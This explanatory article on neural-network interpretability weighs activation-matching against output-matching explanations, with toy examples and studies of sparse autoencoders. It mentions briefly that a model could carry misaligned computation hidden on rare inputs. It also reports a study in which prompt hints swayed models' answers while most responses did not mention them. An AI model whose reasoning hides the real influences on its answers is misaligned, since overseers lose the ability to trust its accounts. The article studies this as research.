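# Should an explanation of a neural network match its activations or its outputs?

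## What does it mean to match a network's activations, or its outputs?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the function does well on a large set of examples. Anyone who has the parameters can calculate exactly what the network will do with a given input. But that calculation may involve billions of multiplications, and a person who followed it line by line would learn almost nothing about why the network answers as it does. Interpretability researchers look for explanations that people can understand. Anthropic (2025), the company that develops the Claude models, describes one branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, as trying to put the transformations inside the network into human-understandable language.

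An explanation of a neural network can be a list of meaningful directions, a diagram of the components that do a certain job, a smaller model, or a paragraph of English. It can be checked against the network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, or against its output, which is the answer itself. An explanation often passes one check and fails the other. It can also pass both while describing steps that the network never takes.

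### Activations, outputs and how to compare them

A network computes in layers, each of which takes in a vector of numbers, transforms it and passes on the result. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position while the network processes an input. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token's position has its own activation at each layer. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream instead of replacing what is already there. Information added by an early layer can therefore stay in the stream until a later layer uses it, or go unused.

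After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, write this step as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where f(x) is the final activation for the text x, g(y) is a fixed vector belonging to token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. The output is this whole distribution, including the probabilities of tokens that never appear on anyone's screen.

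Now suppose an explanation supplies a vector ĥ as its version of the activation h. Representational fidelity is how close ĥ comes to h. The usual measure is squared error, the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², which is easier to read after rescaling:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

with h̄ the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 means the explanation does no better than answering h̄ every time, and a negative value means it does worse than that. Each coordinate counts in proportion to how much it varies. What the network later does with the coordinate plays no part.

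Behavioral fidelity is how closely the explanation matches the network's outputs. A common way to measure it is to replace h with ĥ, run the remaining layers, and compare the new output distribution q with the original p. The KL divergence, Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), does this for one input, and researchers average it over many. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The other common measure is how much the substitution increases cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next). Because cross-entropy compares predictions with the text rather than with the original network's predictions, it can stay the same when a substitution improves some predictions and worsens others, even though the KL divergence is positive. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that when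 one representation replaces another through a learned map, the increase in cross-entropy (counted as zero if negative) equals the information about the answer that the remaining layers could use in the original but cannot get from the replacement.

A third standard is mechanistic fidelity, which means that the explanation goes through the same causal steps as the network. The standard illustration is sorting, which *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses, because many different procedures sort a list and give the same result. Mechanistic fidelity has no agreed unit. Researchers usually test for it by changing a quantity inside the network and the matching quantity in the explanation, then checking whether both respond in the same way.

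### A network with three numbers

Suppose a network's activation at some layer is h = (10u, 0.1v, 0), where u and v are independent random quantities with mean 0 and variance 1. The rest of the network computes y = 10·h₂ + h₃, which equals v. The three coordinates of h have variances 100, 0.01 and 0, so nearly all of the variance is in the first coordinate, which has no effect on the output.

Explanation A keeps only the first coordinate. Its squared error is 0.01, so its explained variance is 1 − 0.01/100.01, or 99.99%. But its output is 0 for every input, because the network's output is 10h₂ and Explanation A drops h₂. The readout weight of 10 multiplies the variance of h₂ by 100, so a small error in the activations becomes an error as large as the output itself.

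Explanation B keeps only the second coordinate. It throws away a variance of 100 and reproduces the output exactly.

Explanation C keeps neither and instead writes v into the third coordinate, which the network never uses. The readout reads that coordinate with a weight of 1, so the output is again exactly v. The squared error on the activations is 100 + 0.01 + 1 = 101.01, slightly worse than guessing the average.

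| Explanation | Reconstruction | Explained variance | Output | Route to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10u, 0, 0) | 99.99% | 0 | none |
| B | (0, 0.1v, 0) | 0.01% | v | h₂, as in the network |
| C | (0, 0, v) | about −1% | v | h₃, unused by the network |

To measure output differences in nats, suppose y sets the probabilities of two tokens, with the first getting 1/(1 + e^−y), and v is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The network then always gives its preferred token a probability of 73%. A gives each token 50%, which is a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. B and C both have a KL divergence of zero.

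B and C both fail on explained variance and pass on KL divergence, and neither metric shows the important difference between them. An intervention that sets h₂ to zero inside the network does show it. The network's output falls to 0, as B predicts, while C predicts no change because its signal travels through h₃.

An explanation can also score well on both measures and still be wrong. Merging A and C gives (10u, 0, v), which has a squared error of 1.01, explains 98.99% of the variance, and reproduces the output exactly. Someone who checked only these scores would accept the explanation and wrongly believe that the network reads its answer from h₃.

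The example is contrived, but the freedom it uses is general. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network, ŷ = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the outputs. Input directions irrelevant to the task add more freedom, so the activations can be almost anything. The paper includes a network that solves its task perfectly while its hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant. Networks with the same activations can also give different outputs if their readout weights differ. The paper's equations also show why C is possible, since readout weights on hidden directions that no training input occupies can take any value without affecting the fit.

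Some networks have less of this freedom. The solutions with the smallest total weights have no idle readout weights, so C would fail on them. Braun and colleagues also show that a network robust to noise in its parameters must use activations whose pattern of similarities reflects the task. Experiments are needed to find out how closely trained language models resemble these special cases, because the theorem covers only networks with two linear layers.

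If two models of the form above give exactly the same distribution for every input, their final activations are the same up to an invertible linear map, provided that the activations and the token vectors each span the whole space. Nielsen and colleagues restate this known result. The three-number network meets neither condition, since no input changes h₃ and the output ignores h₁. Even when both conditions hold, the result requires the outputs to match exactly. For any KL divergence above zero, however small, Nielsen and colleagues construct two models that close together whose final activations are not related by any linear map. They shuffle the token vectors, move the activations along with them, and then lengthen the vectors. Both models become nearly certain of the same token, so their disagreement about the other tokens adds almost nothing to the divergence. They found a similar effect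 in image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures.

In the other direction, Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations carry exactly the same information about the input, they support every task computed from that input equally well. This theorem, too, applies only when the information is exactly the same, so it doesn't cover Explanation A, which is at 99.99% and has lost everything the output depends on.

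### Older versions of the distinction

Cognitive scientists met the problem first, with the mind in place of the network. About four decades ago Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways in which a computer model can match human cognition. It is weakly equivalent if it computes the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, apply the distinction to Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices better than models designed for the individual tasks. It also often goes on fitting those choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which is hard to square with the idea that it decides as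 people do. (Richardson and colleagues use "strong" for a looser standard of their own and call Pylyshyn's "hard".)

Psychologists lacked the evidence to establish strong equivalence. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical paper on such models, argues that none of the usual evidence can decide between rival computational accounts unless the states they postulate correlate with types of brain state. Interpretability researchers have far better evidence, since they can read and overwrite every activation. But even with this access, they still need a criterion for when two procedures count as the same. The weakest criterion is that their inputs and outputs match, and *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) points out that infinitely many algorithms share any given finite table of inputs and outputs. A stricter criterion is hard to define, because *When are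 two algorithms the same?* (2008) holds that the ordinary notion of "the same algorithm" has no precise characterization. A claim of mechanistic fidelity therefore has to specify a level of detail, since it can be true of the main stages of a computation and false of the arithmetic inside them.

The usual word in machine learning is "faithful". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They also point out that many existing tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A model with different outputs cannot be following the same process on the same inputs, so a mismatch in outputs refutes an explanation.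 But the sorting example and explanation C contradict the other half of the assumption, that the same predictions imply the same process. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumption. They consider perfect faithfulness nearly unattainable and call for graded measures that could help users judge when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

### Two recent attempts to say what "faithful" requires

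Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it matches the model's internal mechanisms step by step. They consider explanatory faithfulness the goal of the field. They argue that a network that generalizes to new inputs must have learned some structure, and that this structure, the computation from input to output over learned representations, is already an explanation of what the network does. A researcher's explanation can therefore be right or wrong about that structure.

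Under their formal definition, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate activations at each layer closely match the model's. This is weaker than their requirement elsewhere that the explanation respect the model's causal structure at every stage. Explanation A fails both requirements, because its error appears at the very next step. The merged explanation (10u, 0, v) nearly satisfies the first, capturing 99% of the variance at one layer and matching the next perfectly, but it fails the second. In practice the gap may be narrower than this suggests. Olah observes that forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every operation would probably force them to be the same algorithm. Similarly, matching many intermediate states leaves less room for an explanation to compute them differently from the model. Some room remains, and how much depends on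 what counts as matching "closely".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly concede this point. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at some chosen scale of precision. They add that one must also choose the metric that defines precision, and that this choice depends on what the explanation is for. The three-number network supports this. If we keep the network the same but weight each coordinate's squared error by the square of its readout weight, explained variance becomes 0% for A, 100% for B and −100% for C. The merged explanation also falls to −100%.

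Even people who agree to look only at outputs can end up with opposite rankings. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine explanations that give each feature of the input an importance value. They compare three established criteria. Infidelity measures how badly the values predict the change in the model's score after small alterations to the input. Sufficiency measures how much score is lost when only the top features remain, and comprehensiveness how much is lost when those features go. Their toy model has four features and a score of 20, and removing the features one at a time costs 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. Here is how three explanations fare, with the top two features counted as selected:

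| Importance values | Infidelity (lower is better) | Loss when keeping only the top two (lower is better) | Loss when deleting the top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better in one comparison because the features interact. The first two features matter most when features are removed one at a time, but without the others they produce a score of only 1.

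Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not a fully specified requirement. An explanation has to be accurate, but a list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. The intended use has to settle which is meant, and their worked example is the notice of reasons that American lenders owe to people they turn down. This seems right for the criteria they study, which all depend only on the model's scores. They distinguish a deeper kind of disagreement, about which facts an explanation must match, and illustrate it by contrasting an explanation that the internal computation runs through with one whose removal lowers the score. Whether to match activations or outputs is a disagreement of this kind. Knowing the use still helps, but two people with the same use in mind can disagree about which facts serve it.

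### What each standard is good for

One reason to match outputs is that users and other software act on them, and an error in nats directly measures how far the explanation's predictions stray from the network's. Matching outputs is also simple to test by running the explanation and the network on new inputs and counting the mismatches, which requires no prior agreement about what any internal state means. It also allows a shorter explanation, since one that may ignore u is shorter than one that must include it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to having a shorter description from which one could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. A similar trade-off arises when scientists use a network to study nature. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) accept that a model that reliably predicts a phenomenon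 justifies belief in its predictions. They deny that even perfect accuracy justifies claims about how the phenomenon works, because a model can track outcomes without sharing the phenomenon's structure.

The argument for matching activations is that a network can hold information it is not currently expressing. Transformers commonly do this. The vector at one position may have no effect on the next token but still matter several tokens later, when another position attends to it. Information may also matter only under rare conditions. Suppose the readout of the three-number network were y = 10·h₂ + h₃ + c·h₁, where c is 0 on every tested input and 1 on a few untested ones. All the scores in the first table would stand, and B would still look perfect by its outputs. But when c is 1, the network computes 10u + v. B then recovers about 1% of the variation in the output, and A, which had seemed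 worthless, recovers 99%. A model that computes something misaligned without showing it would be a case like this.

However, a high explained variance would not have shown them the problem. A would score 99.99% whether or not any later layer read u. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, borrowing criteria from Jacqueline Harding, count a pattern of activations as representing a property only if it carries information about that property and the network uses the information, so that removing it would hurt performance. In the altered network, u meets the second condition, but a test would show this only if it included the rare inputs.

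## Should a feature dictionary rebuild activations or preserve outputs?

A feature dictionary is a long list of directions in a network's activation space. Researchers use it to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from the list, then work out what each direction stands for, usually by reading the texts where it is strongest. Early dictionaries for small language models had directions for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers want such lists because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time.

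The main tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. They can train it to rebuild those activations, or to keep the larger network's outputs the same when the SAE's result replaces the activations. Researchers train most SAEs to rebuild activations and check the outputs only afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

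Suppose h is an activation. The SAE's encoder multiplies h by a matrix W, adds a vector b and replaces every negative result with zero:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

The result z is the sparse code. It has many more entries than h, but training drives nearly all of them to zero on any given input. Each entry gives the strength of one dictionary direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results:

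ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b′

Every dᵢ has length 1, and b′ is a fixed offset. Training adjusts W, b, b′ and the directions to minimize the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + φ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared error pulls ĥ towards h, and the other term is a sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than h has dimensions could copy the activation exactly, in a code no easier to read than the activation itself. φ sets the trade-off between accuracy and a sparser code. L0 is the average number of nonzero entries in the code.

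The penalty also makes the SAE record every feature as weaker than it is, an error known as shrinkage. If a direction is present with strength c and is at right angles to all the others, the SAE minimizes (c − z)² + φz, so it records a strength of z = c − φ/2, or zero if c is below φ/2. Newer designs control the number of active entries more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, a BatchTopK SAE applies the same limit to a whole batch of inputs at once, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each entry.

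Google's *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) accompanies a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, their training also penalizes features that are active too often and uses a "Matryoshka" loss, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each rebuild the activation. These refinements affect how the code becomes sparse or how it divides up the activation, but none of them depends on what the network does next.

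### What squared error rewards

Suppose a direction is active on a fraction p of tokens, with an average squared strength of s. Leaving it out of the dictionary raises the squared error by about p·s, while including it raises the penalty by φ·p times its average strength. Neither quantity includes the direction's effect on the output. An SAE with limited capacity therefore learns common, strong directions and is likely to omit a rare or weak one, even if it determines the next token.

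For a small error e = ĥ − h, the KL divergence between the original output and the altered one is approximately ½·eᵀFe. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. If F is the identity matrix, this formula reduces to the squared error, eᵀe, up to the factor of ½. So training on squared error amounts to assuming that the output is equally sensitive to every direction. Explanation A in the three-number network is a case where this assumption fails badly.

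Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) start from this problem in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. (Dan Braun, the first author, is not the Braun of the linear-network paper discussed earlier.) They concede that the problem would be harmless if activations were made of a small, fixed set of true features, because a large enough SAE would find all of them, including the important ones. But larger dictionaries keep splitting features into narrower versions, and in the limit every data point could have its own entry. Dictionary space is therefore always limited, so it matters which features the loss function rewards.

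### Do the errors matter to the network?

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and the part it misses could be either noise or something the network needs. *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) tested this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. Gurnee replaced the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the KL divergence from the original outputs over 2 million tokens. For comparison, Gurnee also replaced the same activations with random points at the same distance from the original, so that the squared error was equal. The SAE's reconstruction changed the outputs 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was smaller, from 0.9 to 1.7.

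Shrinkage did not explain the gap, because the outputs hardly changed when Gurnee shortened the original activation to the length of the SAE's version without changing its direction. Errors accumulating across the text did not explain it either, because the gap was still more than twofold when Gurnee replaced a single token's activation. But the size of the effect varied, with many reconstructions changing the outputs about as much as a typical random point did and many others changing them far more.

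One explanation Gurnee offered was that the comparison was unfair because activations do not fill their space evenly. If a network ignores half of its dimensions, half of a random error has no effect, while an SAE's error falls mostly in the dimensions the network uses. A commenter on the post suggested an explanation more favorable to SAEs. Networks that store many features in few dimensions need some way to filter out small amounts of interference, which would remove a random error spread thinly over every feature but not an error concentrated on a few real features. On this view, the gap could be a sign that SAEs had found roughly the right directions.

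Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested the unfairness explanation in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference within each pair as the direction of the error, so that errors pointed where real activations vary. Most of Gurnee's gap then disappeared. At layer 6, SAE errors and these more realistic errors caused nearly the same KL divergence at equal size, although other layers varied in ways they could not explain.

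SAE errors therefore no longer look pathological, but the corrected result is still awkward for squared error. An ordinary SAE's errors do about as much damage as realistic random errors. If the SAE had learned which parts of the activation matter, its errors would fall in the parts that don't, and would do less damage than random ones.

### High scores without the right features

Gurnee's test compares one kind of error with another, but it doesn't show whether the dictionary's directions are the right ones. That is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of its true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial activations from a known list of features. They placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time, with the most common direction appearing about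 20,000 times as often as the rarest. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

All four SAEs reached an explained variance of about 71%, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while the TopK SAE recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all common ones. In this test, the most common 9% of directions account for nearly 60% of all activity, so a dictionary can miss most directions and still rebuild most of the activation. Differences in frequency don't fully explain the missed directions, however. When Korznikov and colleagues made every direction equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but the BatchTopK SAE closely matched only 3 of the 3,200, with an explained variance of about 67%.

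The test on real activations compared trained SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active entries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best entry detects a concept such as sentiment, and guessing scores 0.50. The editing score is high if swapping entries changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts.

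| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The features of the two SAEs were also almost equally readable. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second model used the description to predict where the feature would be active. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the version with directions close to random.

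That version is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues kept each direction's cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or above, which allows it to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the SAE could still learn a lot. The stricter versions are better evidence. With the limit at 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, explained variance fell to 0.69 but the editing score only to 0.68. Still, across models, layers and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

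Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. The criticism also applies to output measurements, because the version with nearly random directions came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs on cross-entropy and KL divergence and sometimes beat them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovers much of the behavior of one trained on 500 million, as measured by reconstruction and several output tests. It also reports that good scores on such tests do not guarantee that a second training run would find the same features.

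### Training on outputs instead

Braun and colleagues proposed to drop squared error altogether. In their end-to-end SAE, the encoder and decoder work as before, but ĥ then goes through the remaining layers of the network, whose weights stay frozen, and produces an output distribution ŷ. If y is the distribution that the unaltered network gives, the loss is

KL(ŷ, y) + φ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Nothing in it requires ĥ to resemble h. A feature earns its place only by its effect on the output.

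They saw a risk in this from the start. The SAE might preserve the output by a different route, for example by using some transformation in a later layer that the network normally uses for another purpose or not at all, as explanation C did with h₃. So they also trained a variant with a third term,

β/(L − l) · Σ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

where l is the layer with the SAE, L is the number of layers, and the sum runs over the layers in between. Here aₖ is the network's usual activation at layer k, âₖ is the activation when the SAE is in place, and β sets the weight of the term. This downstream term penalizes changes to the later activations but still places no demand on the layer where the SAE sits. Information that no later layer picks up could in principle drop out there.

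Braun and colleagues compared the three objectives on GPT-2 small, using the residual stream just before layer 6. The stream has 768 dimensions and each dictionary started with 46,080 directions. They picked three SAEs that did roughly equal damage to the model's predictions:

| Trained to match | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Increase in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
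| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Outputs | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Outputs and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

GPT-2 small has a cross-entropy of 3.139 nats on this text. An increase of 0.145 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the actual next tokens falls by about 13.5%. At that increase, the ordinary SAE uses two and a half times as many active features as the end-to-end SAE. When each SAE has about 40 active features, cross-entropy rises by 0.228 nats for the ordinary SAE, 0.099 for the end-to-end SAE and 0.124 for the variant with the downstream term.

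The pattern was similar at layers 2 and 10 and in a much smaller model trained on children's stories. Giving the ordinary SAE a bigger dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably improve it. This matters because end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. On automated scores of readability, SAEs with the downstream term did about as well as ordinary ones with equally many active features, and better at layers 2 and 6 when both damaged the model's predictions equally.

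A sceptic could object that an SAE trained on KL divergence is bound to do well on cross-entropy, and that a measure stops being informative once it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues reply that, other things being equal, an explanation is better if it accounts for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to aim for that directly. This is a fair reply about performance, but it leaves open whether the SAE's account matches how the network produces that performance.

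### The same output by another route

Squared error at each layer after the SAE can indicate whether the network computes its predictions differently when the SAE is inserted. The end-to-end SAE had much higher error than the ordinary one at every later layer, even though the two did equal damage to the final predictions.

This is suggestive, but squared error at later layers, as at any other layer, penalizes the loss of information the network doesn't use. An SAE that discarded only unused information would also rebuild later activations badly if that information normally stays in the residual stream. Explanation B in the three-number network had an explained variance near zero even though it took exactly the right route.

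Braun and colleagues' other observation is harder to explain away. They trained each kind of SAE twice, from different random starting values. The two ordinary SAEs learned similar features, as did the two with the downstream term, but the two end-to-end SAEs learned features quite different from each other's. If end-to-end training only removed unused information, the remaining features should have been much the same both times. Instead, many sets of features seem to lead to the same outputs, and the network can hardly be using all of them.

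Adding the downstream term, which matches later activations, brought squared error in the later layers down almost to the level of the ordinary SAE and made the features stable between runs, while keeping most of the reduction in active features. But matching later activations still means matching the network's states, not its causal steps. Braun and colleagues also acknowledge that the term may bring back features with little effect on the output, since those features also contribute to later activations.

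More recent work suggests that ordinary SAEs are less stable than they looked in this comparison. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an SAE trained twice on the same model and data can learn different concepts. One suspected cause is that standard codes allow only positive strengths, so dictionaries often hold a direction and its near opposite as separate features. Instability can therefore occur without training on outputs, though that training made it much worse in GPT-2 small.

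Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2 small's activations along individual dictionary directions and measured how far the outputs moved. At similar sparsity, directions from end-to-end SAEs had the least effect, and directions from ordinary SAEs had at least as much as those from the variant with the downstream term. These results are unexpected given the name "functionally important features". Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end directions have less effect because they are spread more evenly over the space, including parts to which the network hardly responds. The test is limited because it used features that were not active in the text, so it measured what happens when a feature appears where it doesn't belong. Lee and Heimersheim also doubt that equal sparsity is a fair basis for comparison.

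They also extended each SAE's error beyond its actual size. With ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence grew much as it did for realistic random errors. With end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. So the end-to-end SAE makes large errors, but in directions that have little effect on the output up to a point. This is consistent with its training to preserve outputs, but it is a reason to be careful about using such an SAE to predict the effect of altering the activation further.

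### Cheaper ways to bring in the outputs

End-to-end training did not become the standard method, largely because of its cost. Researchers usually collect activations once, shuffle them and train many SAEs on them. Training on outputs requires running the whole model forwards and backwards at every step. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, asked how much of it is necessary. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added a KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, typically between 0.5% and 10% of the total. The loss in this phase is

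½ · (‖h − ĥ‖² + α · KL)

with α reset at every batch so that the two terms are equally large. Unlike Braun's downstream term, the squared error here applies at the SAE's own layer.

The short finetune closed 20–50% of the cross-entropy gap between the model with the SAE and the model without it. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat training end-to-end throughout with 40, 80 or 160 active features, but not with 20. A tiny adjustment to the SAE's weights captured more than half of the benefit, and the benefits of different correction methods were not additive when Karvonen combined them. This suggests that squared-error training leaves one simple source of error. If so, most of what an ordinary SAE learns is compatible with preserving the outputs, and the large differences in efficiency that Braun found don't require a wholly different dictionary.

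Karvonen also compared finetuning on KL alone with finetuning on both KL and squared error. The cross-entropy was practically the same, but KL alone gave much worse squared error. Since using both terms preserved the activations better without noticeably worsening the outputs, there is little reason here to use KL alone.

Karvonen also tested the SAEs on SAEBench, a set of tasks that includes the probing and editing scores described above, and the results were mixed. Finetuning improved both scores for ReLU SAEs but made them worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and went in different directions. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored clearly lower on several tasks than SAEs with similar cross-entropy that were trained to rebuild activations. Karvonen suggests that the end-to-end SAEs may have found different and less useful features,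 or that they may be closer to the network's real computations, which could be more entangled than these tests assume. The SAEBench results do not show which explanation is right, and the work of Korznikov and colleagues gives a further reason not to rely on such scores.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the language model instead of the SAE to reduce the loss added by inserting the SAE. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, inserting an SAE into GPT-4 had raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Chen and colleagues froze a finished SAE inside a model and added a small trainable correction to the model's weight matrices, so that a layer computed Wx + ABx instead of Wx, where A and B are thin matrices with few parameters. They trained the corrections to bring the outputs back to those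 of the original model, which removed 30–55% of the added loss. With seven SAEs inserted at once into Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, the corrections lowered the cross-entropy from 7.83 to 2.78 nats.

The method is fast, and it may be enough for someone who wants a readable model to deploy. The obvious problem with using it to explain the original model is that the later layers have been trained to work with the SAE's version of the activations. A close match in outputs is then partly due to the corrections, so it cannot show that the original layers would have used the dictionary's features in the same way.

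### Output training beyond dictionaries

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) is the newest direct comparison of the two objectives, though it does not involve an SAE. The researchers studied how a hint in the prompt changes a model's reasoning. They took descriptions of everyday moral disputes and added a hint that the writer was in the wrong. They then ran the model on the prompt with and without the hint while holding the response fixed, so any difference in next-token probabilities had to come from the hint.

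Im and colleagues next trained a small module to edit the residual stream about halfway through the model. Given the activations from one of two prompts, the module had to reproduce the effect of the other. One version learned to match the output probabilities and another learned to match the activations. They measured recovery as 1 − (KL divergence with the edit) / (KL divergence without it), so 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no improvement. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the module trained on outputs recovered 47.8% and the one trained on activations recovered 20.4%. On Google's Gemma 4 E4B, training on activations gave a negative recovery. It brought the activations closer to the target than training on outputs did, but left the outputs further from the target than they were without an edit.

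The module trained on KL divergence predictably scored best on that measure. The negative result is more informative, because it shows that an edit can bring an activation closer to the right one and still make the model's behavior worse. It is uncertain how far this applies to SAEs. An SAE rebuilds an activation it has just received, whereas this module has to produce the activation that a different prompt would have caused, which is harder and leaves larger errors.

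Im and colleagues used the output-trained module to form a hypothesis, rather than as an explanation in its own right. They used it to estimate where in the text its edits mattered most, and checked these estimates by removing edits one at a time. The median correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 for estimates based only on the size of the edit. They then tested the hypothesis on the unmodified models by copying activations from one run into the other at those positions. A substantial part of the suggestion's influence passed through the question itself and through filler such as line breaks and punctuation. The suggestion lowered both models' accuracy, but most responses did not mention it. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 62.5%, and a partly manual search found 113 of 500 responses that mentioned the suggestion.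 Gemma's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6%, and the search found 4 mentions.

### Features of the data or features of the model?

These experiments reflect a disagreement about what an activation-trained dictionary describes. Braun and colleagues suspect that it describes the data more than the network. Activations are transformed inputs, so they contain patterns from the text whether or not any later layer uses them. An SAE that rebuilds activations will learn the unused patterns too. In GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues found a direction that had little effect on the output. The ordinary SAE represented it faithfully, but the SAE with the downstream term did not.

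Activations alone don't always show what a network uses. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the network uses only one weighted sum of them, which the next layer computes. The ten activations also vary in other ways, and their distribution doesn't show which sum the network uses. That information is in the next layer's weights. Training on outputs helps here because only errors in that sum affect the result.

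One defense of ordinary SAEs is that researchers can find the features first, then check them by changing a feature inside the network and watching the output. Lee and Heimersheim's results give this some support, since every kind of SAE direction they tried changed the outputs more than a uniformly random direction did. Against their more realistic baseline, though, the result depended on the kind of SAE and its sparsity. A direction that is merely close to the right one will also have an effect, and Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with nearly random directions edited facts as well as trained ones. Intervening can therefore reveal features that don't affect the output, but an effect is much weaker evidence that a feature is one of the network's own units.

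Another reply is that a dictionary's features may not need to match the network's own units exactly. If a model represents red and square separately and the dictionary has a feature for red squares, a reader still learns that the model has registered a red square, which is enough for many purposes. The critics answer that the raw neurons also contain everything the model represents, with no reconstruction error. People use a dictionary because they hope its entries are the pieces the network computes with, and a list of readable patterns in the data would not give them that.

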